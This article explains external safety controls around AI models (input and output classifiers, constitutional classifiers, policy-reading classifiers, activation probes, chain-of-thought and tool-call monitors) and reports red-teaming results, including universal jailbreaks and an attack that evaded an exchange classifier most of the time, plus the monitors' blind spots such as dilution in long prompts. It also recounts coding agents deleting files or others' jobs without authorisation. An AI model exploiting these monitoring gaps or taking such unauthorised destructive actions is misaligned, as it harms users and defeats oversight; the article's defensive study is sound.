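# Classifiers, probes and chain-of-thought monitoring as external safety controls for AI, and their limits

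## What external safety controls are and where they sit

An external safety control is a check that runs alongside an AI model, called the monitored model, and can block, pause or report what that model does. Many of these controls are themselves AI models. A classifier, for example, scores a text on whether it belongs to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind products like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, usually place several checks around each model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on controls for Google's Gemini models, describes separate checks on inputs and outputs as standard for the most capable models.

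### Trained refusal and separate checks

The first defence is in the model itself. Developers use feedback from people or other AI models to train it to refuse harmful requests. The same network produces both the refusals and the answers, so if a prompt gets it to treat a harmful request as acceptable (a jailbreak), the model answers, and without an external control nothing blocks that answer. An external control has its own rules or parameters, and it can block an answer that the monitored model would otherwise give.

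Developers use both because neither is reliable enough alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that training does not yet prevent all misuse. A second layer helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's most capable broadly released model at the time, says the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. Suppose trained refusal fails on 1 harmful prompt in 100 and a classifier misses 1 in 100. If the failures are unrelated, 1 harmful prompt in 10,000 gets past both. If the same prompts defeat both, 1 in 100 still gets through and the second layer adds nothing. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between.

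*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that each filter needs a separate run through a guard model, which adds delay and computing expense. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the new checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. The same post said the checks cannot replace good alignment, meaning a model that behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer.

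### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a user seeks, while misalignment is harmful or unauthorised action that the model takes without a user seeking it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes addressing misuse by blocking malicious people's access to dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, it proposes trying to understand the reasons behind a system's actions and hardening the environments in which the system acts.

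Asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent is plainly misuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* distinguishes college chemistry homework, which Claude should help with, from the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, which it should not. Schedule 1 is the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemist reading the conversation could recognise the harm without knowing anything about the user.

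Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to free disk space on a shared server. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one with an old date and a name that suggests test output, and deletes it. The engineer asked for nothing wrong, and administrators run the same kinds of commands every week. The deletion is harmful because the folder held another team's data, which the command itself does not show.

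This second case is invented, but similar ones are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing filesystems, across 13 agent frameworks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, although it could have belonged to someone else. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux attributed a handful of unexpected file deletions by GPT-5.6 to an "honest mistake" and said they were most common where users had given the agent full access without the usual protections.

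Anthropic uses "misalignment" only for a model that pursues a goal of its own, and lists overeager behaviour and honest mistakes separately. The broader definition covers all three. The distinction matters little for a check that runs before a delete command, because the remedy is to block the command whatever produced it. Prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, is harder to classify because someone does intend the harm, but that person is not the user.

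### From a text to a decision

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Seventy-five English words come to roughly 100 tokens. A classifier takes in the tokens and produces a raw score, the logit, which a standard formula converts into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The developer then decides how cautious to be by setting a threshold, the score at or above which the system acts. The same classifier can give a text a score of 0.88, and the system will let it pass if the threshold is 0.9 but stop it if the threshold is 0.8.

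Two rates describe the effects of that choice. Suppose testers run 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests through a classifier, which flags 90 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of harmful requests flagged, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests flagged, is 2%. A lower threshold might raise these to 95% and 8%, flagging five more harmful requests and sixty more harmless ones. Some developers instead report the false negative rate, the share of harmful requests that get through (10% at the first threshold). The share of alarms that will be false in practice can't be calculated from these rates alone, because it also depends on how rare harmful requests are.

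### The path of a request

The designs that OpenAI and Anthropic have published give six checkpoints when put together, though a given product may lack some of them.

| Checkpoint | What the check examines | What it lacks | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's message, sometimes the earlier conversation | What the model will do with it | Before generation |
| Activations | Numbers computed inside the model at each token | Facts that never entered the model | During generation |
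| Chain of thought | The model's written reasoning, often with its actions | Computation that the model does not write down | During the task, often with a delay |
| Tool call | The command and the user's instructions | The state of the outside world, unless the system supplies it | Before the command runs |
| Answer | The output, alone or with its prompt | What the reader will do with it | Before or during delivery |
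| Later review | Many conversations, from one account or several | Records that the developer does not keep | After the event |

The chemistry request first goes through the prompt check. For Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that determines only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The homework question and the nerve agent request could both trigger it. Flagged content goes to a slower model, which sorts the generated response into a threat category and blocks it if the category is high-risk. In this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. A prompt check can also trigger a milder measure than refusal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the model's context when a classifier detects a likely attempt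 to produce spam or malware. Harmful intent may emerge over several messages, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters take the conversation's history into account.

If the request passes, the model starts to write. For each token, a commercial model computes thousands of activations at every layer. These are the internal numbers it uses to work out what comes next. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. OpenAI, which calls its probes activation classifiers, runs them on Astra in higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. Generation then either ends or resumes. A filter that reads only text can't use this signal, but a probe requires access to the model's internals. OpenAI also has to train and tune its probes separately for each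 model, because activation patterns differ between models.

An answer can be hard to judge without its prompt. A list of temperatures and times, for example, might belong to a recipe or to a weapons protocol. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together.

In the disk-space task, the prompt check correctly allows the request, which is harmless. An agent also takes in file contents, web pages and the output of its own commands. Anthropic scans this material for planted instructions before it reaches the agent, but in this case there are none. Before acting, the agent writes out its reasoning, the chain of thought (CoT), which might include a line such as "this looks like old test output, so removing it is safe". From that line, a monitor could detect that the agent never checked who owned the folder.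 OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra reads the chain of thought together with the agent's actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs, and looks for signs such as destructive changes that the user did not request. A probe may detect less, because if the agent has simply mistaken whose folder it is, there may be no internal pattern of wrongdoing to find.

The agent then makes a tool call, an instruction to other software, in this case to delete the folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode in which a classifier checks such calls before they run. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, but shell commands such as this deletion generally go through it.

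The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict, and the results of earlier commands, which could contain planted instructions. In the disk-space case, if an earlier listing showed that another team owned the folder, the classifier would not receive that listing. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation when the user has not named a particular job, because the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up. A strict rule partly makes up for the missing information by treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The engineer never named the folder, so the agent's choice of it counts as unauthorised.

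Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository has unsaved changes that a command would discard. Anthropic also reports an internal case much like the invented one, in which auto mode flagged a set of deletions that would have stopped training jobs still running on hundreds of processors. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable feature called Auto-review, in which a second model evaluates certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, the closed-off area where the agent may work freely.

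If the deletion had gone ahead, checking the agent's final message would have been of little use, because "Freed 400 gigabytes" would have been true and contained nothing forbidden.

### Blocking and reporting

Some checks delay the action until they return a result. Prompt filters can work this way, as do auto mode and the pause in streaming. Others run in parallel with the model and may act too late. OpenAI's misalignment monitor can pause or end a conversation automatically, but the company says harmful actions can occur first. Some requests from outside software carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can send an alert about them but cannot pause the conversation.

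OpenAI's safety controls for its own training runs and evaluations rely partly on people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run at every token and escalate possible problems to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most serious alerts page staff, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. SecurityBrief, covering OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding agents, wrote that shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

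How much a delay matters depends on the harm. A folder with no backup can be lost in seconds, and a report half an hour later only helps explain the loss. For chemical weapons, OpenAI hypothesises that a malicious user would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, one harmful answer that gets through matters less, and closing the account after a review a week later may still prevent the harm. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and in some cases to human reviewers, who can look at a pattern of requests that seemed acceptable individually. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, for much the same purpose.

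### Whose line the check applies

All of these checks apply criteria that people wrote. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its classifiers, a list of permitted and forbidden content that it uses to generate their training data. OpenAI wrote the taxonomy of threats that its slower model applies. Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules on what to block, and users can edit them.

In the chemistry case, people can decide in advance much of what to forbid, even if they disagree about research with both peaceful and military uses. The disk-space case is harder because the engineer asked for files to be deleted, so a list of forbidden commands would not settle it. Something has to judge whether "free disk space" covered this particular folder, and in auto mode that is a language model. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls it a category mistake to expect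 external controls to suffice, since they too must automate normative judgment (judgment about what is permissible, required or justified in a given case). We can therefore ask both what these controls can detect and whose judgment they rely on.

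## Classifiers that read prompts and answers

To train a classifier, a developer needs examples of both permitted and forbidden texts. In the traditional method, people label thousands of texts under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe texts have in common. By 2023, researchers were using language models to check both the inputs and the outputs of chatbots, as in *Llama Guard*. Two newer designs make more use of the written policy. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a language model generates from the policy, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy along with each text it has to classify.

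### From a constitution to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. One of the system's constitutions concerns chemical weapons. The part on harmful content covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising Schedule 1 chemicals, as well as getting around the controls on their sale. The part on harmless content is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, cleaning products and school laboratory work, and even very basic information about chemical weapons.

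The harmless half also lists planning an assassination and hacking into hospitals, because this classifier is meant to recognise only help with chemical weapons. A verdict of "harmless" therefore means only that the text contains none of the forbidden chemistry. Other safeguards have to deal with other crimes.

Next, a language model writes the examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, because an ordinary version of Claude would decline to write the harmful ones. The model writes requests in all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals.

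Real users write in many languages and styles, so the team varies the examples while keeping their meaning. Software translates and paraphrases them, changes the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also adds harmless queries that contractors supplied. In tests, classifiers generally improved with more data, more kinds of variation and a larger underlying model.

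A synthetic example takes its label from the category the model was writing for, so an ambiguous example can carry the wrong label. This happened with one source of data, a set of new attacks that the team had a model invent to train the prototype's classifiers. The team left this data out of the chemical-weapons version because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories.

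The list of permitted content also helps the classifier catch harmful content. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the synthetic harmless examples, keeping the harmful examples the same, and found that the harmless ones improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. They help because a developer can lower the classifier's threshold only until false alarms become too frequent. A classifier that has learned to recognise ordinary chemistry raises fewer false alarms, so the developer can set a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

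### Scoring an answer as it appears

Anthropic builds the classifiers by further training (fine-tuning) existing language models on these examples. The input classifier receives the prompt inside a template that explains the task, and it learns to complete a sentence stating whether the conversation was harmful.

The team got the best results by starting from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Models already trained to avoid harm did worse. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the earlier training taught them a standard of harm that can differ from the constitution's. Such a model might treat every discussion of explosives as forbidden, for example, when the constitution forbids only those relevant to chemical weapons.

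Answers are harder to check because users expect them to appear word by word. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token. Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let p_t be the estimate after t tokens. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

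loss = λ · L_NTP − Σ (t = 1 to T) [ y · log p_t + (1 − y) · log(1 − p_t) ]

The sum grows when the classifier gives a harmful answer a low probability or a harmless answer a high one. L_NTP measures how badly the network predicts the next token, its original task, and λ sets the weight of this term. Including it helps prevent the network from overfitting to the training labels.

In use, the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after three tokens would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The system stops the answer at the second token, so the third score comes too late to change anything. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then contributes to learning. The team therefore moved gradually from the current score to the highest one:

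p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max (τ ≤ t) σ(z_τ)

Here z_t is the logit after token t, σ converts a logit into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier can block an answer too late, after harmful text has already reached the user. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 96.7% of which the system blocked. They cut off each answer blocked by the output classifier at the token where streaming would have stopped. A language model grader still judged the truncated text harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of all attempts.

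The team set the thresholds last, trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the system could flag at most 5% of single-turn queries and could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, it could add at most 5 points. These limits are separate from the constitution, so two companies could adopt the same constitution and still block quite different numbers of legitimate chemistry queries.

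### How the first system performed

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a broader constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited outsiders to attack the system (red teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No jailbreak they submitted got the system to answer all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test shows that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but not that they can do so at a refusal rate users would accept.

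Sharma and colleagues then built the chemical-weapons version, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone gave harmful answers to 86% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the paper, reports that adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. The system refused an additional 0.38% of real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Conversations in Anthropic's sample averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so about 97% of the text the classifiers processed was input.

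The 0.38% figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. It was also measured with a narrow constitution. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

People doing advanced chemistry were the most likely to be refused, which the average doesn't show because most people on Claude.ai are not asking about chemistry. Among 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that Claude itself had been willing to answer. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions from GPQA, a test with graduate-level science questions, but only 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of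 difficult chemistry, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

The classifiers did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025 than in the first red-teaming programme. According to Anthropic, 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In normal operation, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness.

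### Reading the prompt and answer together

The first system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so neither could evaluate the two together. An output classifier that receives only a list of temperatures and times cannot determine whether the user asked about a recipe or a weapon. The input classifier receives the question but classifies it before the model writes an answer, which may be needed to interpret an ambiguous question.

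Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem. The input classifier's template includes an instruction to flag text it cannot interpret, whatever the subject. This catches some hidden requests, but it could also block a harmless puzzle. It does not catch answers that read as ordinary English and are harmful only in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later testing that found attacks exploiting the separation between the two classifiers.

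Their solution, the exchange classifier, first assesses the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. The classifier then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes, taking the prompt into account. The team used one of its standard input classifiers without special training, because it found that these also worked well on whole exchanges. This setup used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because it ran a larger model over the answers.

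To compare the two systems, Cunningham and colleagues asked red teamers for jailbreaks that would work on eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
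|---|---|---|
| Monitored model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 |
| Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a jailbreak | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the other system's rate of vulnerabilities and refused fewer real requests, but the vulnerability counts are small. It accounted for two of the 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, we would expect it to account for between three and four, given its share of the queries. The chance of two or fewer would then be about one in four, treating each vulnerability as an independent event. The hundred-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak and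 relies on the finder's own estimate of the time spent.

The monitored models also differed. Opus 4 might have refused more of the attacks by itself, or it might have followed an attacker's complicated instructions better. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, since the earlier paper had found that the classifiers mattered more than the model they guarded. The evidence for that finding is fairly good. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the first red-teaming programme, about 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. An input classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. But the people who wrote those prompts had been trying to get past the classifiers, so the test may have understated how much refusal training contributes.

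Results from two later systems make it more likely that the improvement is real. One combined two exchange classifiers and had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. The other, which added a probe, had 1 in 198,000. Both rates are well below that of the separate classifiers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the prompt and answer together, because Anthropic had also updated the underlying models and changed half of the questions. The exchange classifier should do better because it has information that the separate classifiers lacked, but how much better is uncertain.

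It also did not solve the problem permanently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports two attacks on the earlier system that reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, so an attacker who got past the classifiers could expect worse answers. However, in tests on 25 harmful biology prompts, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found an attack that evaded Anthropic's latest deployed exchange classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%.

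### Classifiers that read a policy when they run

A constitutional classifier learns its policy before it receives any user's text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released as a research preview in October 2025, instead receives a written policy along with the text to be classified. It reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict along with its reasoning. It consists of two language models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download. In the version described on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy replaces the model's standing instructions, and another instruction tells the model to end its reply with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

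The policy can be about almost anything. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum finding posts about cheating and a product reviews site screening out reviews that are probably fake. Neither would need to collect thousands of examples first.

OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave a model policies and texts to label, and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts. This was meant to teach the model to apply policies, including ones it had not seen in training. The model's labels therefore depend on the judgment of both the experts it learned to match and whoever writes the policy. For a constitutional classifier, people write the constitution, but a language model produces most of the labelled examples.

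To measure accuracy, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Texts classified correctly under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
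| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

A model that scores 46.3% could be right much more often on each policy, because a text counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy. If there were five policies and errors under each were independent, a model with that score would be right about 86% of the time on each. With ten policies the figure would be 93%, and with two it would be 68%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the table is more useful for comparing the models than for judging how reliable any of them would be on a single policy. The extra training raised scores by 11 to 14 points, but the best system still misclassified nearly half of the texts under at least one policy, which would matter to a company that had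 to enforce all of them.

OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets and reported F1, a score that is high only if the classifier catches most violations and most of its alarms are correct. On a moderation dataset from 2022, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the larger model without the extra training. On ToxicChat, which consists of queries that people sent to a chatbot, the larger safeguard model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher, at 81.0%.

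The reasoning also takes compute, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches, according to OpenAI. The company reduces this with a cascade, as it does for Astra, and runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with some conversations so that users don't have to wait. Outside developers don't need a data centre to run the smaller model, which fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to documentation cited by TechInformed.

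Anthropic's first system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run one model, while OpenAI's figure is the highest share of total compute that its system used across several launches, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which design uses less compute. Reading and reasoning about a long policy for every text should take more compute than producing a single score, other things being equal.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers consider training one for more complex risks. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy. A developer can read the reasoning to look for the source of a mistake, but can't assume that it describes the rule the model applied.

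### When the policy changes

Suppose a company wants its classifier to start allowing questions about a pesticide. With a traditional classifier, people would have to relabel old examples or collect new ones, then retrain the classifier. With a constitutional classifier, the company would move the pesticide from the harmful half of the constitution to the harmless half. A language model could then generate and label new examples, but the company would still need to retrain the classifier and set its threshold again. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company would edit a sentence in the policy, and the change would apply to the next text the model classifies.

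OpenAI uses this speed. It often launches a model with a strict policy and a lot of compute for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policy as it learns which risks arise in practice. Claude Code's auto mode has some of the same flexibility, since users can edit its rules. Anthropic's method is slower, but before a retrained classifier goes into use, the developer measures its false alarms on harmless conversations and sets the threshold accordingly. That step is easy to skip after a quick edit to a policy. A new sentence in the policy could double the false alarms, and nobody would know until users complained or someone ran a test.

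A model that receives a new policy may also fail to follow it. *LPG* (2026), a paper on making policy-reading classifiers more efficient, tested this by deleting from a policy only the rules that a text violated, which changed the correct verdict on that text from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically for this kind of classification, did so in only 36%.

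In most cases, the specialised model kept flagging content that its policy now allowed. The policy still had some effect, though. When the researchers removed all the rules, all three models mostly answered "safe", and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard may have learned what violations usually look like and needed some policy to be present, while giving too little weight to its specific rules. If so, it had much the same weakness as a traditional classifier, even though its input included the policy.

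The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which is larger and also reasons before it answers, so it may well do better. The experiment also doesn't show that retraining is more reliable, because *LPG* did not test a constitutional classifier on the same edit. The closest evidence on retraining comes from Sharma and colleagues, who removed whole groups of permitted content from the training data and saw performance drop each time. This shows that the harmless half of a constitution affects what the classifier learns, but not how precisely the classifier would follow a change to a single rule. With either design, the company with the pesticide would need to test the new version on questions about that pesticide and about similar chemicals that it still wants to forbid.

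## Probes that read a model's internal activations

The classifiers in the previous section have to process text that the monitored model has already processed. A probe avoids most of that work by using activations the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the technique to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who used probes to find out what information each layer of a neural network contained.

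### From activations to a score

The simplest design, a linear probe, calculates a probability from the activations at one token:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The expression w · a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b shifts every score up or down by the same amount. The sum w · a + b is the logit, which σ converts into a probability as before.

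If a model had only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, a probe with weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 would multiply each activation by its weight to get 0.5, −0.5 and 3, which add up to 3. Adding a bias of −1 gives a logit of 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations. Software finds the weights by adjusting them until harmful training examples score high and harmless ones score low.

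The formula has no term for weapons or lies, so if the harmful examples also differ from the harmless ones in topic or style, the weights may reflect that difference instead.

### Training a probe to score an unfinished answer

Cunningham and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's exchange classifier, also trained a linear probe on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Because their training labels applied to whole exchanges but the probe had to produce a score at every token, they made two changes to the usual training method.

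The first was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

A single token can get a high logit by accident, and averaging over several tokens reduces its effect. Suppose one token scores +8 and the other fifteen score −2. The +8 alone corresponds to a probability above 0.999, enough to stop the answer at almost any threshold, but the average of all 16 is (8 − 30) / 16 = −1.375, which gives a probability of about 0.20. At least four of the 16 tokens would have to score +8 for the average to rise above zero. Averaging could therefore miss a very short piece of harmful text, but Cunningham and colleagues expect harmful content to produce high scores over many consecutive tokens. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running score, so the system stores only one number between tokens.

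The other change concerns answers that begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, but one then explains how to make a nerve agent and the other how to store bleach. Every token in the first answer is labelled "harmful" and every token in the second "harmless", so the shared paragraph appears once under each label. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. That could be enough to block the answer about bleach.

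Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token according to the probe's own score:

loss = Σ u_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where u_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty for wrong probabilities that Anthropic also used to train its output classifier, and y is again the label. The softmax weights u_t add up to 1 over the whole exchange, and the highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight.

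Suppose a harmful answer has two scored positions, a harmless opening at −3 and a harmful ending at +3. The opening's penalty is large, about 3.05, because it is labeled "harmful" and the probe gives it only a 0.05 probability of being harmful. But its weight is about 0.0025, so the total loss is only 0.056. If both positions counted equally, the loss would be 1.55, and training would push the opening's score up.

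If a harmless answer gets the same two scores, the loss is about 3.04, because the mistake is at the ending, which has nearly all the weight. A confident false alarm incurs almost the full penalty, which suits a streaming system, where one high score can block the rest of an answer. The probe can't get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless either. The weights still add up to 1, so a harmful answer with no high scores is penalised heavily.

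In the team's tests, the probe let fewer attacks through with either change than with neither, and it worked best with both.

### What a probe costs and how much it catches

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation a probe needs for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that uses all of these activations has about 188,000 weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe performs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Larger models have more activations, but even a probe several times this size would add almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model.

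The estimate leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations. That is reasonable when the monitored model is already running, but a company that wanted to apply a new probe to old conversations would have to run the model on them again, unless it had stored the activations.

The team tested the systems on about 7,000 exchanges in which red teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, which was nearly as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a classifier about a third that size. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it might annoy chemists and biologists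 more than one would expect from its overall refusal rate.

Probes and text classifiers also make somewhat different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank the attacks than the two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone, and Anthropic's production system combines the two.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect a broader property, whether a conversation suggests that significant harm could result. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on real conversations. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen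 negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing would achieve 0.5.

The best probe designs had an average AUROC above 0.91, roughly matching language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using about a million times less computation. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a company that screens millions of conversations can only use thresholds that produce few false alarms. According to a post about the paper, at a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with about 55% for a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The post therefore recommends using probes as initial filters. It also reports that even a little training data from the deployment setting greatly improved them.

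### Why probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

A Google DeepMind study published in January 2026 tested probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders often ask about the same vulnerabilities, so it is hard to catch attackers without also blocking defenders. Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The activations from such prompts take up so much memory that training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The team therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts alone.

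The most basic probe in the study averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each scoring +6, in a prompt whose other 30 tokens each score −2. The average is +1.2, and the probe flags the prompt. If the same request appears among a million tokens that each score −2, the average is almost exactly −2, and the probe misses it.

An attention probe instead takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count most. Even heavily weighted tokens are diluted if the prompt is long enough. A token with 150 times the weight of an ordinary one has about 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.015% in a prompt of a million.

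The team's MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σ (h = 1 to H) max_j (v_h · y_j)

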